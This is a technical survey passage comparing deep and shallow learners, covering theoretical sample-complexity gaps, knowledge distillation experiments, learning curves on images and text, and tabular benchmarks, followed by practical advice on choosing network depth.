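The 2026 paper *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* studies a target with d^ε features, where d is the number of inputs and each feature is a random polynomial of degree k in all of them. A quadratic function combines the features into one number, and a one-variable function turns that number into the label. The features have about d^(k+ε) unknown coefficients in total, and the paper predicts that a three-layer method needs about as many examples. If k = 2 and the label is the combined number itself, the target has degree 4, so a kernel method needs about d⁴ examples. For d = 100 and ε = 1/2, that is about 100,000 examples for the three-layer method and 100 million for the kernel method.

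*Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* replaces gradient descent with a spectral method, which estimates the features from the leading eigenvectors of a large matrix. Each entry of this matrix is an average over the examples, weighted by their labels. The proof shows that the matrix has the right values along the true features if ε is below 1/3. It also shows that the second stage works if it receives the true features. The predicted gap depends on a conjecture that the leading eigenvectors recover those features. In simulations with ε = 1/2, which is outside the proved range, and d between 80 and 140, the error changed near d^2.5 examples, as predicted.

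*The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (Bruna, 2026) analyses a network whose layers all train at the same time. For two layers of features, the input is a d × d grid. The first layer takes the same weighted sum of every column and applies an activation function, leaving d numbers. The second layer takes a weighted sum of those and applies the activation function again. With K layers, the input is a K-dimensional array of d^K numbers, but the target has only Kd unknown weights.

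Up to logarithmic factors, joint training on a stream of fresh examples needs d^(K−1) examples to recover these weights, and a spectral method needs about d^⌈K/2⌉ (K/2 is rounded up). For K = 4 and d = 100, each input has 100 million numbers, joint training needs about a million examples, and the spectral method needs about 10,000. The limit on kernels implies that a kernel method would need about 100 million examples to learn even the linear part of the target.

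The result for joint training requires starting weights that already overlap slightly with the true ones, with the right combination of signs. A random start satisfies this with a probability that doesn't shrink as d grows. Training must also maximise the correlation between output and label instead of minimising the squared error. The squared error adds a term of order d^(−1/2) to the gradient that carries no information about the target, while the useful part is initially of order d^(−(K−1)/2). For K = 4 and d = 100, these are 0.1 and 0.001, so the useless term dominates.

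### Gaps that outgrow every power of d

Bruna also proves a lower bound for shallow networks, but on their width rather than their training data. Under additional conditions on the activation function, a shallow network has a squared error of at least ε unless its width exceeds d^(C/ε^(1/p)), where C is a positive constant and p describes how slowly the target's high-degree parts shrink. For a fixed ε, this width is polynomial in d, with an exponent that grows as ε decreases.

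Safran and Lee (2021) found a similar dependence on the error in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*. Their target is 1 inside a ball around the origin, with a radius between 1 and 2, and 0 outside it. They compare an ordinary two-layer network with one that has an extra nonlinearity that clips its output to between 0 and 1. Gradient descent trains only the clipped network's output neuron and leaves its random hidden layer fixed. This network can reach any chosen error with a number of examples polynomial in d and in one over the error. Nichani and colleagues put that polynomial at about d³⁶, which is 10³⁶ examples for d = 10.

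Safran and Lee prove two bounds for the two-layer network, each for a specially chosen input distribution. When inputs are sometimes extremely far from the origin, the network needs width exponential in d to get its error below the order of 1/d⁴. More data cannot reduce the required width, because the bound holds even for someone who knows λ and the input distribution exactly.

The other distribution is bounded: each input is the sum of two random unit vectors. There, the bound concerns the time that gradient descent needs to reach an error of ε. For ε between about 1/d² and 1/400, the time is at least of order

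(2 + d√ε)^(c/√ε),

where c is a positive constant. At a fixed error this is again a power of d. It becomes exponential in d when the permitted error shrinks to the order of 1/d², an accuracy that the stronger network can still reach in polynomial time.

Nichani and colleagues base their separation on the target ReLU(xᵀAx), shifted to have mean zero. Their three-layer network reaches an error of order d^(−1/6) with slightly more than d⁴ examples. To match that error, a two-layer network needs a width or a largest weight of at least e^(C·d^(1/12)·log d), for some constant C > 0. If the width is polynomial, gradient descent with ordinary step sizes needs superpolynomially many steps to reach weights that large.

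This bound outgrows every power of d, but very slowly, since d^(1/12) is 1.8 for a thousand inputs and 3.2 for a million. The three-layer network's accuracy is also modest. For d = 1,000, d^(−1/6) is 0.32, which is multiplied by an unspecified constant, while always predicting the average gives an error of about 0.68. Dandi and colleagues later described the result as a superpolynomial requirement on samples, but the theorem bounds width and weight size.

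Networks with large weights could in principle need a lot of data. Safran and Lee point out that two-layer networks with exponentially large weights form such a rich family that learning an arbitrary member takes exponentially many examples. Their own targets are far simpler, because the only unknown is λ, and someone who knows that the target is a ball can estimate λ from a few examples near the boundary. Safran and Lee leave a lower bound on data for future work. Parkinson and colleagues obtained one by penalising large weights, but their exponential gap does not carry over to gradient descent without a penalty.

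## Shallow networks trained to copy deep ones

The opening section gave a formula for converting a trained deep network into an extremely wide two-layer one. A more practical way to get a shallow network with similar predictions is to train it on the deep network's outputs. Researchers call this model compression or knowledge distillation. The network that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the one that copies them is the student. Training a student this way can show whether a shallow network of practical size is able to express what a deep one has learned from real speech or photographs.

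### Speech and photographs

In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) trained shallow students on a deep teacher's logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. If the scores for three classes are 10, 20 and 30, the probabilities are about 0.000000002, 0.00005 and 0.9999. A student trained on the scores has to learn all three classes, including the first two, which it could ignore if it were trained on the probabilities.

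Ba and Caruana's speech task, TIMIT, is to identify the speech sound in a short stretch of audio. The teacher was an ensemble of nine networks, each with a convolutional layer and three more hidden layers. The ensemble had 125 million parameters in total. The students were two-layer networks. No unlabelled recordings were available, so they reused the 1.1 million training examples and replaced the labels with the teacher's scores.

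The image experiments used the 50,000 labelled training photographs in CIFAR-10, along with a million unlabelled ones from a similar collection. The teacher was an ensemble of four networks with three convolutional layers each. Students without convolution did badly in early trials, so the final student had two hidden layers, a convolutional one followed by one with 30,000 ordinary units.

| Student | Parameters | Error with original labels | Error when copying | Teacher's error |
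|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT, 8,000 units | 12 million | 23.1% | 21.6% | 18.5% |
| TIMIT, 400,000 units | 180 million | 23.6% | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| CIFAR-10, one convolutional layer | 70 million | 21.8% | 14.2% | 11.0% |

No student matched its own teacher. But the smaller speech student did as well as a network with three hidden layers and the same number of parameters, which had an error of 21.9% after training on the original labels. The larger speech student came within half a percentage point of a single convolutional network. On TIMIT, then, a two-layer network of practical size can predict about as accurately as some deep networks, even though training it on the original labels did not achieve that accuracy.

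The image result is less convincing because the student had over 30 times as many parameters as any one of the teacher's four networks and was still three points worse than the ensemble.

### How many convolutional layers the student needs

Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a better teacher and smaller students. The teacher, an ensemble of 16 networks with eight convolutional layers each, reached 93.8% accuracy. The best single network of this kind reached 92.8%. An automated search chose the layer widths and training settings for every student, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain a poor result.

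The results below compare students with 10 million parameters to networks of the same design trained on the original labels. Each network also had one ordinary hidden layer after its convolutional layers.

| Convolutional layers | Accuracy with original labels | Accuracy when copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| 2 | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 91.2% | 91.9% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 92.6% |

Urban and colleagues concluded that a student needs at least three or four convolutional layers for high accuracy. Going from one layer to four added about 7 points of accuracy when training on the original labels and 5 points when copying the teacher, so copying removed only about a quarter of the advantage of depth. Width was a poor substitute for depth. A student with one convolutional layer and 31.6 million parameters was slightly less accurate than one with two layers and 1 million parameters.

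Students with a single hidden layer and no convolution reached only 70.2%. Adding hidden layers without convolution barely helped, as students with two reached 74.3% and those with five reached 71.5%. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the lack of convolution.

These failures do not prove that a shallow network cannot express the teacher's function, since a wide enough one can. Urban and colleagues capped the number of parameters, so a student may have been too small, or training may have stopped short of the best weights. They report accuracy on new images but not how closely each student fitted the teacher's scores during training, so their results do not rule out either explanation.

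### Recent students with fewer layers

Engineers now use copying mainly to make large models faster, and they rarely reduce them to as few as two layers. Jeon, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Shallow-π*, cut a robot controller from 18 transformer layers to 6, and its success rate on simulated tasks fell by less than one percentage point. In *Decoder-based Sense Knowledge Distillation* (2026), 16-layer students of the 32-layer language model Llama-3-8B scored only slightly lower on question-answering tests, but students with fewer layers scored much lower. *From Deep to Shallow* (2026) merged four blocks of the 18-layer image network ResNet18, which lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.4 points.

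The robot result is weak evidence about training a shallow network from scratch, because the student starts with layers copied from the teacher. When Jeon and colleagues trained a 4-layer student without further help from the teacher, it still succeeded 92.3% of the time, compared with 94.2% when it had that help.

Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) make a cleaner comparison in a particle physics paper, *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* They trained student transformers of the same width but with different numbers of blocks to recognise the sprays of particles, called jets, that top quarks produce. Each block contains several layers, so even the smallest student has more than two. They set each classifier to accept half of the top-quark jets and counted how many other jets it accepted.

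| Student | Trained on labels only | Also copying a strong teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 block | 1 in 222 | 1 in 257 |
| 2 blocks | 1 in 300 | 1 in 435 |
| 10 blocks | 1 in 394 | 1 in 588 |

A two-block network trained with a teacher did better than a ten-block network trained without one. But the ten-block network gained more from the teacher, so depth still helped when networks were trained to copy. Each result comes from a single training run.

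### Counting the data

If a shallow network fails on the original labels but succeeds when trained to copy a deep one, it can express the function, so the failure was due to estimation or optimization error. Copying changes both the labels and the course of training, so success alone doesn't show which error caused the failure.

Ba and Caruana's CIFAR-10 student was trained on 21 times as many images as its teacher but required no more human labels. Each image came with ten scores instead of the name of one class. On TIMIT, the student and teacher had the same number of inputs, but each of the student's came with 183 scores. Urban and colleagues made 160 randomly altered versions of each of their 40,000 training images, without adding new photographs, and had the teacher score all 6.4 million.

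The labels used to train the teacher also count as training data. The strong teacher in the jet experiment had first trained on 100 million other labelled jets, all simulated. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also tried a teacher trained only on the same 1.2 million jets as the students. The two-block student then let through 1 in 408, still slightly better than the ten-block network trained without a teacher, though a gap this small could be chance. On a second measure, which covers all acceptance thresholds, its lead was about three times the usual variation between runs.

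### Why copying helps

More inputs may account for part of the gain on CIFAR-10, but they are not essential, since the speech and jet students did better than the label-trained networks after training on the same inputs. Ba and Caruana still expect new inputs to help, because a teacher's scores on its own training examples partly reflect overfitting.

Another explanation is that the teacher's scores show which wrong answers are nearly right. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, tested this against label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct class to all the others equally. They used CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, and gave the student a tenth of the teacher's data. The student reached 35.4% accuracy when trained on labels. Label smoothing added 0.4 points, and copying the teacher added 25.5.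 The gains from copying shrank when the student received only the teacher's top answer for each image, so the pattern among the wrong answers matters.

Much of that large gain also comes from labels the student never saw, because the teacher had trained on ten times as many. When both trained on the full data set, copying added only 2.1 points. These experiments did not compare shallow students with deep teachers, but Urban and colleagues found the largest gain in their shallowest convolutional students.

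A teacher may also correct wrong labels. Ba and Caruana suggested this for TIMIT, where an automatic procedure had mislabelled some of the audio, but did not test it. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) studied linear models that learn from noisy labels and then retrain on labels from a model of the same kind. The best labels for retraining were more extreme than the original model's probabilities, so softer labels are not always better when the training data is noisy.

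Copying could also make training faster. Suppose that examples of a certain kind belong to class 1 with probability 0.7 and to class 0 otherwise. Their original labels have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which adds noise to the weight updates. A perfect teacher outputs 0.7 for every such example, which removes that noise. For a family of models that includes logistic regression, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) proved in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* that training on the original labels and training on the teacher's outputs lead to the same solution, but that copying the teacher gets close to it in fewer steps. The advantage grows with the variance of the labels.

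If every step uses a new example, fewer steps also mean fewer examples, but the teacher in that case already outputs the true probabilities. With a fixed data set, the theorem gives faster training but no better final model. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) builds a similar limit into a formula for language models by assuming, rather than measuring, that copying the best teacher is no better than training on unlimited labelled data.

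Faster training does not fully explain the results on TIMIT. Ba and Caruana found that shallow networks trained on the original labels began to overfit before they became as accurate as deep ones, so training them longer would not have closed the gap. Their students hardly overfitted. Urban and colleagues found that dropout and weight decay, two standard protections against overfitting, made their students perform worse. Both findings suggest that training on the teacher's scores already limits overfitting, which reduces estimation error.

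### Copying and lower bounds on data

A successful copy does not contradict a lower bound for learning from scratch, because training a deep teacher first is a different learning rule. For example, in subset parity on 20 bits, once Gaussian elimination has found the subset from 30 labelled strings, it can label all 1,048,576 possible strings, and a suitable kernel method can fit them exactly. The whole procedure uses only the 30 original labels, but the kernel method still needs the large training set, which is consistent with the lower bound.

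The same applies to Parkinson and colleagues' two-layer learner, which memorises its sample unless the sample is exponentially large. This would still be true if the three-layer learner supplied the labels, because a lower bound of this kind is on the number of labelled inputs, whatever the source of the labels. The two-layer learner would then need exponentially many inputs, but no more original labels than the three-layer learner.

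Copying can avoid such a bound if the teacher supplies something other than the final answers. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied the parity of k unknown bits out of d, with two-layer networks as both teacher and student. Learning this parity from labels by gradient descent takes at least on the order of d^(k−1) examples. A perfect teacher's answers are identical to the labels, so learning from them takes just as many.

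A teacher saved partway through training is more useful, because its outputs still correlate with the individual relevant bits. A student that copies this version first and then the finished teacher needs about 2^k·d²/ε² examples to reach an error of ε. For d = 100, k = 6 and ε = 0.1, that is 64 million examples instead of 10 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms.

In Panigrahi and colleagues' experiment with these values of d and k, a student with 100 hidden units learned the parity perfectly with help from one unfinished version of the teacher, but only if that version was saved in the middle of the teacher's sudden rise in accuracy. The labels contained no errors, and the teacher's outputs were made almost as all-or-nothing as ordinary labels, so neither noise removal nor soft outputs explain the gain. The unfinished teacher made the relevant bits easier to find. The count of the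 student's training examples excludes those used to train the teacher, which had to find those bits from the labels alone.

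## Depth and data on real images, text and tables

Most of the gaps so far concern target functions that theorists designed. Nobody can write down the function that maps a photograph to the word "cat", so researchers have to measure how much data learners of each depth need to learn it. They do this by plotting learning curves of test error against the number of training examples.

### Level and slope

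Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, found that the error of image classifiers closely follows

error(n) = α + ηn^γ,

where γ is negative and α is the error that would remain with unlimited data. They describe each curve by its level, the error e_N on the full training set of N examples, and by its slope, a number β that they call data-reliance. Multiplying the amount of data by k changes the error to about

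e_N + (1/√k − 1)β.

With a quarter of the data, the error rises by β. With four times the data, it falls by half of β.

Suppose a shallow model has an error of 20% with β = 4 points, and a deep one has an error of 22% with β = 10 points. The shallow model is better on this data set, but the deep one overtakes it once there are 2.25 times as many examples. A comparison at one data set size would not show this. The error curves may also never meet if approximation or optimization error keeps the shallow model's error above the deep model's.

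A fair comparison also has to hold the models' size or computation equal, since extra layers usually add parameters and computation. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) recommends reporting the number of stored parameters, the amount of training and the computation per prediction separately.

A single data set cannot show exponential growth in the input dimension d. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Suppose a shallow network needed eight times as many of these photographs as a deep one. That factor of eight fits both a power law, about d^0.26, and an exponential, 2^(d/1,024). For photographs twice as wide and twice as high, the power law gives a factor of 11 and the exponential gives 4,096. Enlarging the same photographs would not show which formula is right, because the new pixels nearly repeat their neighbours and the task hardly changes. A different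 data set with more inputs would also differ in many other ways that could affect the factor.

### Images

An early test came close to varying the dimension. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures on Problems with Many Factors of Variation*, Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues (2007) took handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and rotated them, put random noise or pieces of photographs behind them, or combined rotation with photographs. Every learner had 10,000 training images per task. The deep networks had three hidden layers and were first pretrained without labels. The table shows the error rates of one of these networks, a version with a single hidden layer, and two standard shallow learners.

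| Digits | Gaussian SVM | Two-layer network | Two-layer, pretrained | Three hidden layers, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Rotated | 10.4 | 17.6 | 12.1 | 12.3 |
| Random background | 14.6 | 20.0 | 9.8 | 6.7 |
| Photo background | 22.6 | 27.4 | 16.2 | 16.3 |
| Rotated, photo background | 32.6 | 42.2 | 31.8 | 28.5 |

The SVM did best on rotated digits. Larochelle and colleagues suggest that 10,000 images cover the possibilities well when only one factor of variation has been added. A random background adds hundreds of independently varying pixels, and on those images the SVM made twice as many errors as the deep network. Bengio and LeCun's argument about local kernels predicts this pattern.

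The results are less informative about depth. On random backgrounds, pretraining cut the two-layer network's error by about 10 points, and two more hidden layers cut it by another 3. On photo backgrounds, the extra layers made no difference. Part of the gain from pretraining may come from width, because the pretrained two-layer network could have far more hidden units than the ordinary one. In a preliminary trial on photographs of toys, the deep networks had errors of 48% and 52%, compared with about 43% for both shallow learners, because large enough deep models did not fit in memory. Each task used only one training-set size, so the results cannot show how quickly each learner's error falls with more data.

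None of these networks used convolution. Convolution reduces the amount of training data a network needs at any depth, because a detector that has learned to recognise an ear in one corner of an image also works in the rest of the image. Comparing a fully connected shallow network with a deep convolutional one therefore mixes the effects of depth and convolution. Urban and colleagues separated these effects in the experiments described in the previous section, but they did not vary the amount of data.

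In studies that varied both the depth of a convolutional network and the amount of training data, extra layers have sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. *A test case for application of convolutional neural networks* (2018) sorted weather maps into four types. A network with four convolutional layers reached 64% accuracy with 500 maps, over 80% with 1,000 and 93% with 12,000, and a network with two was less accurate at every size. *Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Image Classification* (2017) found that accuracy on scanned documents tended to fall as convolutional layers were added. It fell sharply beyond two layers when the training set was below a tenth of its full size (a tenth was 32,000 documents in one collection).

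In a third case, the deeper network did better only when it had more training data. *ML-based approach to classification and generation of structured light propagation* (2026) compared a small convolutional network with ResNet-18. (A ResNet has shortcut connections that add a layer's input to its output, and the number in its name counts its layers.) The small network was slightly better with 25 training images per class, and ResNet-18 was better with 50 and 75. ResNet-18 is also the larger network, so depth may not be the only reason. *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities* (2026) reports a similar tendency among larger ResNets. Models with fewer parameters often did slightly better on small training sets, and the 152-layer network was rarely the best.

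More depth can hurt even when every network is large enough to fit its training data. Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, found that test error first fell and then rose as they added layers, both in ResNets and in the kernels that describe lazy training of convolutional networks. The turning point is likely to depend on the design. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) compared three families of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and found that extra layers helped mainly in designs that kept training manageable.

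Pretraining on other images removes much of the penalty for small data sets. Hoiem and colleagues took ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained them further on 25 to 400 images per class from CIFAR-100. Deeper networks had lower errors across this range, and their data-reliance was about the same or slightly lower. They also had more parameters, but that does not fully explain their advantage. An ensemble of six ResNet-18s, with about 70 million parameters in total, had a higher error and a higher data-reliance than one ResNet-101 with 45 million.

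When a shallow learner does badly, more training data will not always help. *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity* (2019) tested how well classifiers detect a faint pattern in noise. An SVM stopped improving before 10,000 training examples, while ResNet-18 kept improving until about 300,000.

### Text

In studies of language models, a transformer "layer" is a block containing an attention step, which combines information from different words, and a small two-layer network. Even a one-layer transformer is therefore deeper than the two-layer networks in the theory.

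In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters at many depths. They kept each total fixed by narrowing the small networks inside the blocks as they added blocks. In *Loopback Transformer*, Ouyang, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared standard transformers of 16 to 64 layers at two sizes, also making the deeper ones narrower. Training length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

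| Study | Parameters | Training tokens | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petty and colleagues | 41 million | 131 billion | 5 layers |
| Petty and colleagues | 134 million | 131 billion | 12 layers |
| Petty and colleagues | 374 million | 131 billion | 24 layers |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 374 million | 7.5 billion | 24 layers |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 778 million | 15.6 billion | 24 layers |

Petty and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among. From the smallest model size to the largest, one-layer models had 1.59, 1.86 and 1.99 times the perplexity of the best model of the same size. Adding a second layer closed most of this gap, and going from two layers to four helped much less.

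A shortage of text probably doesn't explain the one-layer models' poor results. At 374 million parameters, Petty and colleagues trained on 350 tokens per parameter, while Ouyang and colleagues trained on 20. If shallow transformers mainly lacked data, the best depth should have been lower in the study with 17 times as much text, but it was 24 layers in both. This is only a rough check, because the two studies used different text, narrowed their models in different ways and tested a limited set of depths.

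Other comparisons also suggest that the benefit of depth levels off. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that 36 layers beat 9 when both models had 1.01 billion parameters and used the same computation. In *MobileLLM* (2024), models with about 133 million parameters averaged 43.9% on eight reasoning tests with 18 layers and 44.8% with 24, and stayed at about that level up to 62. Too many layers can do harm. At 64 layers, the loss of Ouyang and colleagues' standard transformers was above its minimum by 0.076 for the smaller size and 0.035 for the larger. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) reports that at a fixed width of 512, going beyond 16 layers raised the test loss even though each layer added parameters.

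As with images, the design affects where this happens. Ouyang and colleagues also built a transformer that runs its input twice through a shared stack of layers and changes how later layers reuse earlier results. At the larger size, this model did best with 48 layers.

Petty and colleagues then trained their models further on tasks that require new combinations of familiar words and structures. On three of the four tasks, accuracy levelled off after two to six layers. Deeper models kept an advantage even over shallower ones with the same perplexity. Two of the tasks tested new sentence structures separately, such as clauses nested more deeply than in training, and even the deepest models consistently failed on those structures. Depth helped mainly with familiar words in new positions, although the usual argument for depth is that it helps with nested structure.

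To say how much extra text a shallower model needs, one needs a formula that includes both depth and data. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, fitted one to about 200 results from an earlier family of language models:

loss = c₁/m^0.98 + c₂/ℓ^1.2 + c₃/D^0.30 + L₀,

where m is the width, ℓ is the number of layers, D is the number of training tokens, and the remaining letters are constants. Doubling the depth slightly more than halves the second term.

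In this formula, removing layers at a fixed width raises the whole learning curve by a constant amount. If that amount is a tenth of the deeper model's data term, c₃/D^0.30, the shallower model needs about 42% more tokens to catch up. If it is half the data term, the shallower model needs ten times as many, and if it equals or exceeds the data term, no number of tokens is enough. The extra data a shallower model needs therefore depends on how much text the deeper model has already used, and it can become infinite without any exponential law.

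The formula fits well, with an average error of 0.4%, but Liu and colleagues assumed that depth and data contribute separate terms. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) makes the same assumption. Neither fit tests whether shallower transformers have steeper learning curves, as the claim about data would require.

Studies of trained language models give some reason to doubt that the models use depth to build up a hierarchy. In the Random Hierarchy Model, where deep networks need about n_c·m^L examples, Cagnetta and colleagues found that successive layers learn successive levels. But Liu and colleagues found that most middle layers of language models make small changes of similar size, and argue that these layers mainly average out one another's errors. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B one at a time. Skipping a layer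 in the second half hardly affected the predictions for later tokens, and harder problems did not make the model rely on deeper layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports similar underuse of depth across model sizes, training methods and levels of difficulty.

Models may still perform worse without those layers. Csordás and colleagues also compared 132 published models and found that deeper ones scored higher, even after adjusting for other measures of scale.

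### Tables

The standard shallow learner for tables of customer records, patient records or machine readings is the boosted-tree model. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. The trees form a single layer of features, although each tree may apply several tests in sequence.

*TabArena* (2025), a regularly updated benchmark, compared 16 models on 51 tabular data sets. Well-designed neural networks trained only on the table at hand did about as well as boosted trees or better. Their performance depends heavily on training details. *OmniTabBench* (2026) found that a plain fully connected network was not competitive, but that RealMLP, a carefully tuned version, was much better.

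By October 2026, pretrained deep models had moved well ahead. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the rankings on TabArena and on BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with more large tables. The ranks here for LightGBM and XGBoost, two widely used boosted-tree programs, are for tuned versions that combine several models.

| | TabArena | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|
| Data sets under 10,000 rows | 29 | 80 |
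| 10,000 to 100,000 rows | 20 | 35 |
| Over 100,000 rows | 2 | 27 |
| Methods compared | 99 | 41 |
| Rank of LightGBM | 25 | 19 |
| Rank of XGBoost | 36 | 25 |

Both benchmarks use Elo ratings, as in chess. The ratings imply that Causilo, a pretrained model used without tuning, beats LightGBM on about 89% of data sets in TabArena and 74% in BeyondArena. *Beyond IID* (2026), the paper that introduced BeyondArena, includes tables whose test rows come from a later period than the training rows or from new groups, such as patients not in the training data. Such tables make the benchmark harder for reasons unrelated to size.

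The lead of pretrained models over boosted trees seems to shrink as tables grow. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared the pretrained model TabPFN-3 with CatBoost, another boosted-tree program. TabPFN-3 won on 13 of 14 loan-default data sets, but its relative advantage fell by 1.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in rows. Its developer, Prior Labs, still reports in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that, on tables with up to a million rows and 200 columns, the model beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the strongest methods on BeyondArena's large tables are tuned combinations of fully connected networks trained from scratch on each table. Rankings by size deserve some caution, since *OmniTabBench* found that the order of methods varied widely when it used fewer than 50 data sets.

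Pretrained models can outperform others on tables with few rows because they have already trained on other data. Developers train them on artificial tables, which a program generates by drawing a random network of causes and effects and sampling rows from it. During training, the model receives some rows with their labels and learns to predict the labels of other rows. On a real table, it predicts the missing labels from the labeled rows in one pass, without changing its weights. It has already learned which kinds of relationships between columns are common, so a few hundred rows may be enough to find the one that applies.

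The training recipe that Cheng and colleagues describe has 550,000 steps of 64 tables each, or about 35 million tables. Most have 1,024 rows, which makes tens of billions of rows in total. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) estimates that leading models of this type are trained on 40 billion to more than 100 billion rows. A boosted-tree model trained on a 500-row table uses only those 500 rows. The comparison is useful to someone choosing a method, but it doesn't show that depth reduces the total amount of data needed.

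Cheng and colleagues improved both the artificial tables and the network design of an existing model, and could partly separate the two effects. On tasks with numerical answers, the model's rating rose by 336 points, 228 of which came from the better tables alone. On classification tasks, it rose by 76 points, of which only 12 came from the tables and the rest from changes to the network, including an extra pass over the columns and rows.

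### Choosing a depth

Checking for a suitable pretrained model is the most useful step. If one exists, a small data set is no reason to avoid depth, as the results on CIFAR-100 and on small tables show. Without one, a shallower model is often safer when examples are scarce, but the amount of data at which depth starts to help varies by task. In the cases above, the deeper network was already ahead with 50 images per class for patterns of light, while extra layers still hurt with tens of thousands of scanned documents.

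A practitioner can test whether more data would favour a deep or a shallow model on a particular task by training both on all the data and again on a random quarter of it. In Hoiem and colleagues' formula, the increase in error on the smaller set is β, the data-reliance. If the deep model is slightly worse on the full data but has a larger β, collecting more data should favour it. If the shallow model's error hardly changes between the two runs, more data will not help it much.

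Depth looks most promising when many irrelevant things vary at once, as with the digits on random backgrounds, and when a convolutional design can reuse local patterns. Tables usually lack such patterns because most columns have their own meaning and no natural order. *OmniTabBench* recommends boosted trees as a quick check before building anything more complex, because they train much faster than neural networks. For language models, one or two layers are too few, but the benefit of adding layers levels off early enough that Petty and colleagues recommend shallower models than usual for a given number of parameters.

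Their reason is speed. Layers run one after another, so at a fixed number of parameters the time per training step grows roughly in proportion to depth, and a shallower model can train on more text in the same number of hours. *Nemotron-Flash* recommends choosing depth and width by measuring latency on the device that will run the model. Deeper models also need more memory during training. *Index SLM Technical Report* notes that parameters grow as ℓh² and stored intermediate results as ℓh, where ℓ is the number of layers and h is the width. Quadrupling the layers at a fixed number of parameters therefore halves the width and doubles this memory. If a deep model is accurate but too slow, a shallower one trained on its outputs may keep much of the accuracy, as Ba and Caruana found for speech.

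Shallow models can also be easier to inspect. For a kernel method, one can list the training examples that most influenced a prediction. To learn what the layers of a language model do, Csordás and colleagues had to remove them and trace the effects on the rest. But this advantage disappears when the shallow model is very large, because few people could follow a sum of thousands of trees or a two-layer network as wide as the largest student model Ba and Caruana trained on speech.
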